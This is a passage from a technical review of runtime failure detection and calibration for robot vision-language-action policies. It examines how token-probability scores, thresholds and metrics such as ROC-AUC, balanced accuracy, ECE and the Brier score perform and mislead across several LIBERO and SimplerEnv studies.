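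Changing the scene can have the same effect as changing the task. Xu and colleagues fitted thresholds to successes in familiar conditions, then had real robots fold a crumpled towel or clean up a spill with a towel of a new colour. The monitor sometimes flagged nearly every success. The successful rollouts were often slow or jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps have counted as failures. Fitting separate thresholds to each condition worked better but requires successful rollouts from every new condition. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes the related point that a useful score must distinguish failures from unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that worn hardware and drifting sensors can invalidate the guarantee even if the task stays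 the same.

False alarms can also be spread unevenly across the seen tasks, because the guarantee covers only the rate for all of those tasks combined. With ten tasks and the same number of successful runs on each, a 10% rate could mean that the monitor stops every successful run on one task and none on the other nine.

### Youden's index

A developer who has recorded failures can use them to choose the threshold. Tang and colleagues do this with Youden's index, a statistic from medical testing:

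$$J(h) = \text{share of failures caught} - \text{share of successes stopped}$$

They compute J for each possible threshold on half of their labelled rollouts, choose the threshold with the highest J, and keep it fixed for the other half.

Choosing a threshold by maximizing Youden's index doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose one threshold catches 60% of failures and stops 10% of runs that would have succeeded, while a lower one catches 90% and stops 30%. Their indices are 0.5 and 0.6, so maximizing the index selects the second. A developer with a 10% false-alarm target would have to choose the first. The index also gives a percentage point of missed failures the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, which is hard to justify if a missed failure breaks a glass and a false alarm causes a short pause.

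Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index, so choosing the threshold that maximises J also maximises balanced accuracy on the calibration rollouts. If one paper sets its threshold using labelled failures and another uses only successes, comparing their balanced accuracies may therefore favour the first.

### What the performance measures hide

**ROC-AUC** measures how well a score ranks failed rollouts above successful ones. *SAFE* computes it from each rollout's peak score. Suppose two failures have peaks of 0.9 and 0.6, and two successes have peaks of 0.7 and 0.3. The failure has the higher peak in three of the four possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 75%. A value well below 50% means failures tend to have lower scores than successes.

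Computing ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so a high value doesn't show that a developer could find a good one in advance. Comparing peaks is equivalent to trying every constant threshold, so it may undervalue a score that works only with one that changes over time. It also ignores timing, because a peak at the last step counts as much as one before the robot drops the pot. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore also computes ROC-AUC over individual time steps, using human labels of when the failure began. The two versions can rank detectors differently. For OpenVLA, the paper's own detector ranked first when ROC-AUC was computed over time steps, but not when it was computed over rollouts.

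**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, at a given threshold. If a policy fails in 10 of 500 rollouts, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an ordinary accuracy of 98% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a monitor makes more often. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises no alarm on 60% of successes scores 75%, as does one that catches 60% of failures and raises no alarm on 90% of successes. A failure also counts as caught if the alarm comes at any point in the rollout, even too late to prevent the failure.

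Some papers also report "weighted accuracy", but Park and colleagues' figures aren't comparable with Xu and colleagues' because the two define it differently. Park and colleagues' formula is equal to ordinary accuracy. Xu and colleagues give a formula with the weights swapped, so catching failures counts for more when failures are rare.

*SAFE* measures **detection time** as the fraction of the rollout completed when the score first crosses the threshold, averaged over failed rollouts, with a missed failure counted as 1. A monitor that always raises the alarm at the first step has the best possible detection time but is useless, so *SAFE* plots detection time against balanced accuracy. Park and colleagues report time-weighted accuracy, which combines the two measures by giving a failure caught halfway through the rollout half the credit of one caught at the start.

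An earlier alarm is not always better, because the robot may still be doing well when the alarm sounds. *FailureSpot* treats an alarm at the onset of failure, or slightly before it, as ideal. Park and colleagues measure the average gap between alarm and onset, but alarms that are far too early and far too late can cancel out in the average. The onset can also be unclear, since a robot that freezes may recover or stay stuck. *SAFE* asked its annotators to mark when they would have taken over. If a plausible attempt ran out of time, they marked its end.

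### Failed rollouts last longer

The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot completes the task, but a failed rollout continues until the step limit. Failures are therefore always the longest rollouts, and a detector that only counts steps (s_t = t) separates them perfectly from successes, as *SAFE* points out.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured the effect on LIBERO-Spatial. Successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures 28, and the number of steps alone gave a ROC-AUC of 100%. Two detectors also scored 100% on whole rollouts, which is no better than the step count.

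A running sum benefits from length directly. If entropy averages 0.5 at every step of every rollout, it sums to 100 over a success of 200 steps and to 260 over a failure of 520. A peak score benefits as well, just as the largest NLL tends to rise with the number of tokens. Suppose the score is pure noise with a 0.2% chance of crossing the threshold at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one alarm is then

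$$1 - 0.998^{200} \approx 33\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.998^{520} \approx 65\%$$

The noise triggers an alarm in 65% of failures and no alarm in 67% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. Its ROC-AUC is 72%, because the highest of the 720 values in a pair of rollouts has a 520 in 720 chance of falling in the longer one. Real scores are similar at neighbouring steps, which reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. Tang and colleagues use the highest windowed average over a whole LIBERO rollout, so length may have contributed to their results.

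Functional conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem, because a successful rollout can't raise a false alarm after it ends, while a failed one keeps producing scores. If the calibration method extends short successes by repeating their last score, their running sums stay flat after they end. The sum for a failed rollout keeps rising and will probably cross the threshold eventually.

*SAFE* deals with this by cutting every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one before it computes ROC-AUC on LIBERO. If the quickest success took 180 steps, the test uses only the first 180 steps of every attempt at that task. This makes the comparison fair within a task, but it discards later evidence, such as the robot dropping a pot at step 300. One unusually quick success can also shorten the test for all the other rollouts of that task.

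*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* proposes an alternative that can include later steps. At each step, it compares only rollouts still running, so all of them have lasted equally long. The paper also treats rollout length as a baseline that every detector should beat. This seems right, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably in trouble, and a timer can detect that without token probabilities.

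### Easy and hard tasks

A test that pools tasks of different difficulty is unfair even if the lengths are equal. In Tang and colleagues' LIBERO-10 rollouts, OpenVLA succeeded 80% of the time at putting a cream cheese box and butter in a basket, but only 22% at putting two moka pots on a stove. Most failures therefore come from the harder tasks. A score that is always higher for moka pots than for butter will appear to predict failure even if it is unrelated to what the robot does in a particular attempt.

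Tang and colleagues' success rates for all ten tasks show how large this effect could be. A score that only ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, giving every rollout of a task the same value, would have a pooled ROC-AUC of about 69%, but exactly 50% within each task. A score that happens to be higher on easy tasks may instead have a pooled ROC-AUC below 50%, even if it is useful within each task. Cutting rollouts at a different step for each task can add to the distortion, because a running sum tends to be higher for a hard task cut at 300 steps than for an easy one cut at 150.

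*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found a severe version of this problem among software agents. A predictor given only each task's difficulty had a ROC-AUC of 94.5% on pooled tasks but necessarily 50% within tasks. In one set of experiments, predictors that used the agent's behaviour reached 73 to 75% on pooled tasks but only 50 to 54% within tasks. Robots may differ, but the same check is easy to make by computing ROC-AUC separately for each task and then averaging.

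Recognising a hard task can still be useful, for example to ask a person for help before the robot starts, but it isn't enough to decide which attempt to interrupt, or when. Very early alarms are therefore especially suspect. One of *SAFE*'s detectors flagged 40% of π0-FAST's LIBERO failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. There was little behaviour to assess by then, so the detector may have been responding to a difficult task or starting arrangement.

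*SAFE*'s experiment on a real arm avoids both problems. Every rollout of a task ran for the same fixed time, even if the robot succeeded early. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of the 13 tasks, so neither a rollout's length nor its task could reveal the outcome.

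## How well the scores tell failed runs from successful ones

Most tests of the four token scores use OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where the scores separate failures from successes about as well as chance. Results are better for some other policies and tasks, with a ROC-AUC as high as 84.5% on one LIBERO suite. Rollout length and differences in task difficulty may partly explain these better results.

### The SAFE experiments

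*SAFE* tested all four scores with OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 in simulation, and with π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. The simulated tests used ten tasks with 50 rollouts each. The real test used 13 tasks, from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, with 60 rollouts each. *SAFE* repeated the simulated tests with three random seeds and the real test with five. Each seed drew a new set of three unseen tasks, which gave 150 unseen rollouts in simulation and 180 on the arm.

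The table shows the mean ROC-AUC, in percent, and its standard deviation across seeds:

| Score | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π0-FAST, seen | π0-FAST, unseen | Real arm, seen | Real arm, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest NLL | 50.3 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 6.3 | 61.3 ± 9.6 | 69.4 ± 13.6 | 53.7 ± 3.5 | 48.6 ± 3.0 |
| Average NLL | 44.1 ± 1.3 | 51.6 ± 1.8 | 52.5 ± 3.4 | 58.0 ± 5.6 | 51.6 ± 3.1 | 47.3 ± 4.3 |
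| Largest entropy | 52.9 ± 4.4 | 53.1 ± 7.7 | 46.7 ± 13.3 | 63.0 ± 19.6 | 59.2 ± 3.1 | 53.5 ± 3.2 |
| Average entropy | 45.3 ± 1.8 | 50.0 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 1.2 | 58.6 ± 3.5 | 50.7 ± 4.0 | 46.1 ± 4.8 |

For OpenVLA on unseen tasks, the four scores have ROC-AUCs of 50.0 to 53.8%. None is clearly different from guessing, because a random score on 150 rollouts, about half of them failures, would have a ROC-AUC with a standard deviation of about five percentage points around 50%. The same is true of the real arm, where the ROC-AUCs range from 46.1 to 53.5%. Failures on the real arm were hard to detect by any method. Even the best detector in *SAFE*, which uses internal features, reached only 64.2% on unseen tasks there.

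π0-FAST in simulation did better, at 58.0 to 69.4%. However, the 69.4% for largest NLL is the mean of only three seeds that differed widely. If the seeds were independent, a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to above 100%. For average entropy, whose results were more consistent, it would run from 50 to 67%. The intervals are only a rough guide, because different seeds reuse some of the same rollouts. *SAFE* attributes the large standard deviations to the choice of tasks, since failures are harder to detect on some tasks than on others.

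The gap between seen and unseen tasks also shows how noisy the results are. In both simulated settings, all four token scores did better on unseen tasks, by as much as 16 points for largest entropy with π0-FAST, but on the real arm all four did worse. The scores need no training, and the researchers used the seen tasks only to choose between the current value and the running sum, which should slightly favour the seen tasks. The differences probably come from which tasks happened to be in each group.

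### The largest value or the average

In the table, the largest value beats the corresponding average in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except entropy for π0-FAST on seen tasks. The evidence for using the largest value is weaker than it looks, because NLL and entropy come from the same rollouts and are closely related, so the 12 comparisons are not independent. Many of the gaps are also smaller than the standard deviations. All the scores were presumably computed on the same task splits, so the difference between two scores could vary less across seeds than either score does. Checking that would require the results for each seed, but *SAFE* reports only means and standard deviations.

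The biggest gap on unseen tasks, 11 points between largest and average NLL for π0-FAST, may arise because failed runs produce more tokens. *SAFE* describes the main failure of π0-FAST on LIBERO as unstable movement that takes the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. Jerky movements contain more high-frequency components, so FAST probably needs more tokens to encode them, and having more tokens tends in itself to raise the largest NLL. Largest NLL might therefore reflect sequence length more than low confidence. Consistent with this, OpenVLA always generates seven tokens, and its gaps on unseen tasks are only two to three points. Comparing largest NLL with a plain token count would test the explanation.

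Neither NLL nor entropy is consistently better. For π0-FAST, largest NLL did best in simulation, while largest entropy did best on the real arm.

### The same scores with an alarm threshold

A year later, Park and colleagues repeated the OpenVLA test on LIBERO-10 with their own rollouts, of which 51.0% succeeded. They measured how well each score worked as an alarm, with time-varying thresholds fitted to successful rollouts. The results are averages over three seeds and three target false-alarm rates (15, 20 and 25%):

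| Score | Balanced accuracy, seen (%) | Balanced accuracy, unseen (%) | Time-weighted accuracy, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest NLL | 49.4 ± 5.4 | 52.5 ± 3.3 | 48.8 ± 2.2 |
| Average NLL | 50.6 ± 3.9 | 49.5 ± 2.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 |
| Largest entropy | 51.4 ± 6.5 | 52.1 ± 3.1 | 48.8 ± 3.3 |
| Average entropy | 51.3 ± 2.0 | 49.1 ± 5.9 | 45.6 ± 3.2 |

Balanced accuracy is close to 50% throughout, so the alarms went off about as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Time-weighted accuracy, which rewards early detection, is even lower. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a time-weighted accuracy of exactly 50%, because it gets full credit for successful runs and none for failed ones. On unseen tasks, all four token scores fell slightly below 50% on this measure.

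Park and colleagues appear to have used full-length rollouts. Failed rollouts last longer, so this should have made failures easier to catch, but the scores stayed near 50%. The largest values did about three points better than the averages on unseen tasks but had no consistent advantage on seen ones, so this test doesn't show which is better to use either.

### Better results on other LIBERO suites

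Tang and colleagues also used OpenVLA but tested it on four LIBERO suites. Their baseline averages the entropy of the seven tokens at each step, then averages those values over the whole rollout. They ran 500 rollouts per suite and tested on the half they had not used for tuning.

The next table compares their results with two simple alternatives. The first is a score that ranks tasks by difficulty alone, using Tang and colleagues' success rate for each task. The second is a monitor that never raises an alarm, so its accuracy equals the policy's success rate.

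| Suite | ROC-AUC, mean entropy | ROC-AUC, task difficulty only | Accuracy, mean entropy | Accuracy, no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 72% | 89.2% | 79.6% |
| Object | 54.2% | 65% | 74.4% | 68.0% |
| Goal | 64.1% | 71% | 75.5% | 76.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 46.8% | 69% | 62.2% | 54.2% |

The Spatial result is by far the best that any of these studies reports for a plain token score with OpenVLA on LIBERO. Task difficulty alone cannot explain a result this high, so entropy must have differed between failed and successful attempts at the same task. The Goal result, 64.1%, is lower than a score could reach just by ranking the tasks by difficulty. The Object and LIBERO-10 results are within about one standard deviation of guessing.

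Accuracy makes the scores look better than they are, because most rollouts succeed. On Goal, an accuracy of 75.5% is no better than never raising an alarm, assuming the test half had the same success rate as the whole suite. On LIBERO-10, the accuracy of 62.2% is above the 54.2% for no alarms, which is surprising for a score with a ROC-AUC below 50%. A single threshold can work better than the ranking as a whole, but the gain may not hold on new rollouts.

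Even on Spatial, the high ROC-AUC doesn't show that entropy could have warned of a failure in time to prevent it. The score averages entropy over the whole rollout, including the steps after the robot has dropped the bowl. If the policy becomes uncertain only after that mistake, those steps raise the average without giving a useful warning. The full average is also unavailable until the rollout ends, so a monitor would have to use a running average instead.

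Tang and colleagues tried replacing the average over time with the highest entropy in the rollout, the average of the highest 5% of values, and a smooth approximation of the maximum. All three did consistently worse. They attribute this to brief, harmless spikes in entropy that also occur in successful rollouts while the robot is handling an object. This suggests that an alarm triggered by a single uncertain moment would stop many robots that were about to succeed. The largest value had a small advantage in *SAFE*, but there it was taken over the tokens within one decision, so the two results don't conflict.

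### Why the studies differ

The way the rollouts were split for testing is unlikely to explain the large difference in ROC-AUC between the favourable result on Spatial and the poor results on LIBERO-10. Tang and colleagues split the rollouts of each suite in half, whereas *SAFE* and Park and colleagues held out whole tasks, but an untrained score has almost nothing to overfit under either split.

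How the studies combine scores over time probably doesn't explain it either. *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to equal length, so its running sum of average entropy ranks them in the same order as the mean. All three studies found results near 50% for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, although they used different thresholds and treated rollout length differently.

The suite therefore seems to matter most. Tang and colleagues explain that LIBERO-10 tasks are longer and have several stages, so a brief mistake may have little effect on an average over hundreds of steps. They call this the "Averaging Trap". But mean entropy also did much worse on Object and Goal than on Spatial, even though their tasks are shorter than those in LIBERO-10. Repeating the Spatial test with equal rollout lengths, and computing ROC-AUC separately for each task, would show how much of the 84.5% remains.

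### Failures that look more confident

Several ROC-AUC results are below 50%, which means failed rollouts tended to have lower uncertainty than successful ones. For OpenVLA on seen tasks, *SAFE* reports 44.1% for average NLL and 45.3% for average entropy, using the better of the two versions of each score.

If a score's ROC-AUC were reliably below 50%, a developer could reverse the score and treat high confidence as the warning. Reversing average NLL for OpenVLA would raise its ROC-AUC from 44.1% to 55.9% on seen tasks, but lower it from 51.6% to 48.4% on unseen tasks. Tang and colleagues' result for LIBERO-10 also falls on both sides of 50%, at 47% on the test half and 51% on the half used for tuning. Small departures from 50% may come from chance or from the mix of easy and hard tasks.

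*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, which analysed each task separately, gives stronger evidence of a reversal. The researchers ran OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA, another model that generates action tokens, in SimplerEnv, a simulator that reproduces real robot set-ups. Each model attempted four tasks, each in 500 scenes with randomly chosen objects and positions. Two engineers watched the 908 successful runs and rated their quality as high, medium or low, and a third settled disagreements. A robot that lifted an object smoothly on the first try received a high rating, and one that dropped it several times received a low one.

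For each run, the researchers averaged token entropy over tokens and time. They also tested scores based on the highest probability, the margin between the top two candidates, and DeepGini. These scores gave similar results for OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. For π0, they took token probabilities from a discrete representation that precedes the denoising steps. Those are not probabilities of the movements the robot carried out, so the π0 results provide little evidence about the token scores.

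Among SpatialVLA's successful runs, higher entropy correlated with lower quality on all four tasks, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.60. For OpenVLA, the correlation was 0.44 for picking up an object but −0.08 for moving one object near another. OpenVLA had fewer than ten successful runs on each of the other two tasks, too few to draw conclusions.

The study also compares successes of each quality level with failures. It reports the probability that a random success has higher entropy than a random failure, and subtracting this from 100% gives the ROC-AUC. The values for all successes are averages of the three quality levels, weighted by the number of runs:

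| Policy and task | Successes out of 500 | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA, pick up | 191 | 90% | 73% | 48% | 81% |
| SpatialVLA, move near | 104 | 65% | 41% | 42% | 54% |
| SpatialVLA, put in | 42 | 63% | 47% | – | 57% |
| SpatialVLA, put on | 69 | 71% | 73% | 55% | 67% |
| OpenVLA, pick up | 32 | 48% | 38% | 29% | 42% |
| OpenVLA, move near | 69 | 39% | 38% | 42% | 40% |

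Average entropy distinguished failed runs from successful ones well when SpatialVLA picked up objects, especially when the successes were smooth. It could not distinguish failures from clumsy successes, which suggests that entropy partly reflects how well the robot moves, not only whether it will complete the task.

For OpenVLA, failures had lower entropy than successes on both tasks. The result for picking up objects is based on only 32 successes and could be due to chance. The result for moving objects is about 2.5 standard deviations below 50%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

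In tasks that involved picking up objects, OpenVLA's entropy was higher in clumsy successes than in smooth ones, but about as low in failures as in smooth successes. An alarm that stopped the robot when entropy rose above a threshold would tend to interrupt clumsy attempts that were going to work and miss many of the failures.

In some of those failures, the robot barely moved. The researchers report that in OpenVLA's failed runs the robot often didn't move at all, and suggest that this happens when the model can't locate the target object. They recommend separately checking that the robot moves a minimum amount. *SAFE* similarly found that in most of OpenVLA's failures on LIBERO, the robot froze or shook around one position.

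### Stronger and weaker policies

The SimplerEnv researchers argue that uncertainty scores become more useful as the policy improves, because a weak policy behaves in much the same way whether it succeeds or fails. Their results fit this explanation. SpatialVLA picked up the object in 38.2% of scenes, compared with 6.4% for OpenVLA, and its entropy was far more informative. In Tang and colleagues' tests, entropy also worked best on the suite where OpenVLA succeeded most often. But OpenVLA succeeded almost as often on Goal, where entropy was much less useful. SpatialVLA and OpenVLA also encode their movements differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

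Testing the idea on LIBERO-10 would require a policy that generates tokens and succeeds much more often than OpenVLA, which had success rates of 51 to 54% in the studies above. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports success rates of 95.4% for π0.5, a successor to π0, and 94.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, but both policies output continuous movements, so the token scores don't apply to them.

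Token probabilities may still contain useful information about failure, despite these poor results. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* trained a predictor on the action probabilities from successful and failed rollouts, and it predicted success competitively with *SAFE*'s detector, which uses the policy's internal features. The four plain scores use fixed formulas to reduce each decision to one number, which may discard much of the information such a predictor can use.

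## Whether confidence matches the chance of success

Token probabilities could also be used to forecast success. If a policy gives its tokens an average probability of 0.8, a person might expect the robot to succeed 80% of the time. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the robot actually succeeds. Calibrated confidence would let a developer set the threshold for asking for help from how bad each kind of mistake is. If a broken glass is ten times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the robot should ask for help whenever its chance of success is below 90%.

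A well-calibrated confidence score may still not separate failures from successes. If a policy succeeds 53% of the time and its confidence is always 0.53, the score is perfectly calibrated, but its ROC-AUC is 50%. Conversely, if the confidence is 0.9 before every success and 0.8 before every failure, the ROC-AUC is 100%, but the confidence is far too high before failures.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

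To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort rollouts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that succeeded:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar c_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

Bin b contains n_b of the N rollouts and has an average confidence of c̄_b and a success rate of ȳ_b. Suppose one bin has 50 rollouts with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80% succeed, and another has 50 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 70% succeed. Confidence and success rate differ by 0.1 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.1. If all 100 rollouts were in a single bin, the ECE would be zero, because the average confidence and the overall success rate are both 0.75.

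The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the robot succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, and lower scores are better. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* splits the Brier score into two parts, where η is the actual success rate among rollouts with the same confidence:

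$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(c-\eta)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(1-\eta)\right]$$

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second is small when confidence sorts the rollouts into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. A constant forecast at the true success rate p makes the first part zero and the second p(1 − p), so its Brier score is 0.249 when the success rate is 53%. Forecasting 0.9 for every success and 0.8 for every failure gives a worse score, 0.306, even though it separates them perfectly. Confidence with a poor Brier score can therefore still contain useful information that recalibration would recover.

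In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested four methods with π0.5, including a constant forecast that gave every rollout the success rate of a small set of earlier rollouts. This forecast had the lowest ECE, 0.017, but its ROC-AUC was 50%, equivalent to chance. Their own detector, which uses internal features, had an ECE of 0.062 and a ROC-AUC of 87.6%.

### Confidence before the first movement

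Zollo and Zemel were the first to study calibration in VLAs. They tested four token-based models on four LIBERO suites, and versions of OpenVLA with weights compressed to 8 and 4 bits on three of those suites. They ran 500 trials for each of the 22 combinations of model and suite. They measured confidence as the arithmetic mean of the chosen tokens' probabilities at the first time step, before the robot moves. They chose this moment because a robot should signal low confidence as early as possible, and because an average taken later may include steps after the robot has failed.

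The table gives their results for the uncompressed models. The last column is p(1 − p), the Brier score from always forecasting the measured success rate, p.

| Model | Suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
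| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct | Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| MolmoAct | Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| MolmoAct | Goal | 84.6% | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| MolmoAct | LIBERO-10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| UniVLA | Object | 96.2% | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| UniVLA | Goal | 95.8% | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
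| UniVLA | LIBERO-10 | 93.2% | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| NORA | Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| NORA | Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA | LIBERO-10 | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |

ECE ranges from 0.046 for MolmoAct on Object to 0.381 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. The lowest values are close to the measured ECE of about 0.03 that even a perfectly calibrated policy would have if its success rate were near 94% and its confidence varied slightly. This error arises because Zollo and Zemel used 12 bins of about 42 trials each, so each bin's success rate varied by chance. Compressing OpenVLA made little difference, with ECEs of 0.057 to 0.161 for the compressed versions.

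The models differ in the direction of their errors. If OpenVLA's confidence on LIBERO-10 was too high in every bin, it averaged about 0.91, while the policy succeeded 53% of the time. UniVLA and NORA were underconfident on their easiest suites. UniVLA succeeded 97% of the time on Spatial, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so its ECE of 0.162 there must come mostly from underconfidence.

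OpenVLA and MolmoAct generally had lower ECEs on suites where they succeeded more often, while UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest that this is because OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn to predict tokens that directly represent action dimensions, whereas UniVLA's latent codes and NORA's compressed chunks represent the movement less directly. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four suites for most models.

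For all four models, the Brier score fell (improved) as the success rate rose. Part of that improvement is automatic, because a constant forecast equal to the success rate p scores p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1. UniVLA's 0.064 on Spatial is more than twice what that constant forecast would score, though it is much better than OpenVLA's 0.150.

### Comparison with a constant forecast

In all 22 combinations, always forecasting the true success rate gives a better Brier score than using the policy's confidence. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the constant forecast scores 0.249 and the policy's confidence scores 0.398. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because the success rate of the 500 trials is known only in hindsight. If a developer instead used the success rate from n earlier trials of the same tasks, the expected Brier score would be p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n), where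 p is the true success rate. With 20 earlier trials, that is 0.261 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, still far better than 0.398. For the closest combinations, such as OpenVLA on Object, the developer would need about 50 trials to match the policy's confidence.

Zollo and Zemel ran a related control, in which they replaced every trial's confidence with the policy's average confidence on that suite. This keeps any overall over- or underconfidence but removes the differences between trials. The Brier score can be rewritten to show what each constant removes:

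$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) + (\bar c - p)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(c) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(c, y)$$

Zollo and Zemel's control removes the last two terms. A constant equal to the true success rate also removes the second. Variation in confidence improves the score only if confidence is enough higher in successful trials that 2Cov(c, y) exceeds Var(c). Zollo and Zemel found that their control generally changed the Brier score little, so differences in confidence between trials had little net effect on it. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a constant of 0.91 would score about 0.394, almost the same as the measured 0.398.

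They also conclude that agreement between average confidence and success rate explains only part of the link between success and calibration. Their control had larger effects on log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Log loss rises sharply when a policy fails despite near-certain confidence.

### Which token probability to use

Zollo and Zemel compared four ways of combining the token probabilities. The geometric mean and the lowest probability correspond to average NLL and largest NLL. The table shows averages over the four models and four suites, and adds a forecaster that always reports a confidence of 1:

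| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.522 |
| Geometric mean | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.525 |
| Highest token probability | 0.148 | 0.148 | 2.010 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.665 |
| Always 1 | 0.147 | 0.147 | infinite |

The arithmetic mean did best, but its ECE was only slightly lower than that of always predicting success. Using the highest token probability is nearly the same as always predicting success. For OpenVLA, MolmoAct and NORA, its ECE equals the failure rate to within rounding, which suggests that at least one token had a probability close to 1 in almost every trial.

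The best choice also varied by model. UniVLA's ECE was 0.049 with the highest probability and 0.123 with the arithmetic mean, while the lowest probability worked best for MolmoAct, with an ECE of 0.083. Taking the highest value raises confidence and taking the lowest reduces it, so each may simply have offset a model's general underconfidence or overconfidence.

### Confidence during the task

A robot can often gather more information before doing anything risky, for example by holding its gripper above a wine glass. Zollo and Zemel therefore measured calibration at 100 points from the start to the end of a trial, using OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on Spatial, Object and Goal.

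In all six settings, ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through the trial, then levelled off or worsened. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed trials tended to be widest near the middle. It had closed by the end, because the policy's confidence in its next movement could be high even after the attempt had failed. UniVLA's calibration also improved and then worsened.

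Huang and colleagues also found that calibration improved once the robot was moving. They used a version of OpenVLA that generates tokens, although they call it OpenVLA-OFT, a name that usually refers to the model with continuous outputs. Averaged over three suites, the ECE of its token probabilities fell from 0.212 before the first movement to 0.092 halfway through. The Brier score fell from 0.222 to 0.176, still slightly worse than the 0.167 from always predicting each suite's success rate.

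A monitor could not use these halfway points directly, because the halfway point of a trial is unknown until the trial ends. Failed trials also run to the step limit. If a success takes 100 steps and a failure takes 220, the halfway comparison is between step 50 of the success and step 110 of the failure, when the robot in the failed trial may already have dropped the object. Zollo and Zemel present their analysis as a retrospective diagnostic and suggest that a real monitor could estimate progress from elapsed time or camera images.

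They also tried averaging confidence over the last five steps and over all steps so far. The five-step average improved the Brier score around the middle of the task. With the average over all steps, the Brier score kept improving until the end, but ECE generally got worse. Failed trials had lower average confidence than successful ones, but the values were so close that even the least confident trials had high confidence, though almost none of them succeeded. Such a score is a poor estimate of the chance of success but is useful for ranking trials, which fits the high ROC-AUC that Tang and colleagues found for average entropy over whole rollouts on Spatial.

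### Averaging over reworded instructions

Zollo and Zemel's first repair addresses changes in confidence caused by the wording of the instruction. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write 20 paraphrases of each instruction. For example, "pick up the black bowl" became "lift the black bowl" or "grasp the black bowl". The policy processes the same image with each paraphrase ℓ_j, and the new confidence is the average:

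$$c_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} c(\text{image}, \ell_j)$$

The robot still carries out the movement generated from the original instruction. This prompt ensemble reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The improvements were small for NORA and UniVLA on Spatial, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly, from 0.113 to 0.114. More paraphrases generally helped, and the improvements persisted when the researchers changed their request to GPT-4o-mini.

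The Brier score improved much less, by 3 to 4% for OpenVLA. The prompt ensemble beat the constant forecast in only three of the 12 combinations of model and suite, by 0.001 or less. This may be partly because the paraphrases often lead to different movements, so the average includes confidence in movements the robot never makes. Depending on the suite, OpenVLA's first movement matched the one for the original instruction in all six dimensions other than the gripper for only 10 to 43% of paraphrases.

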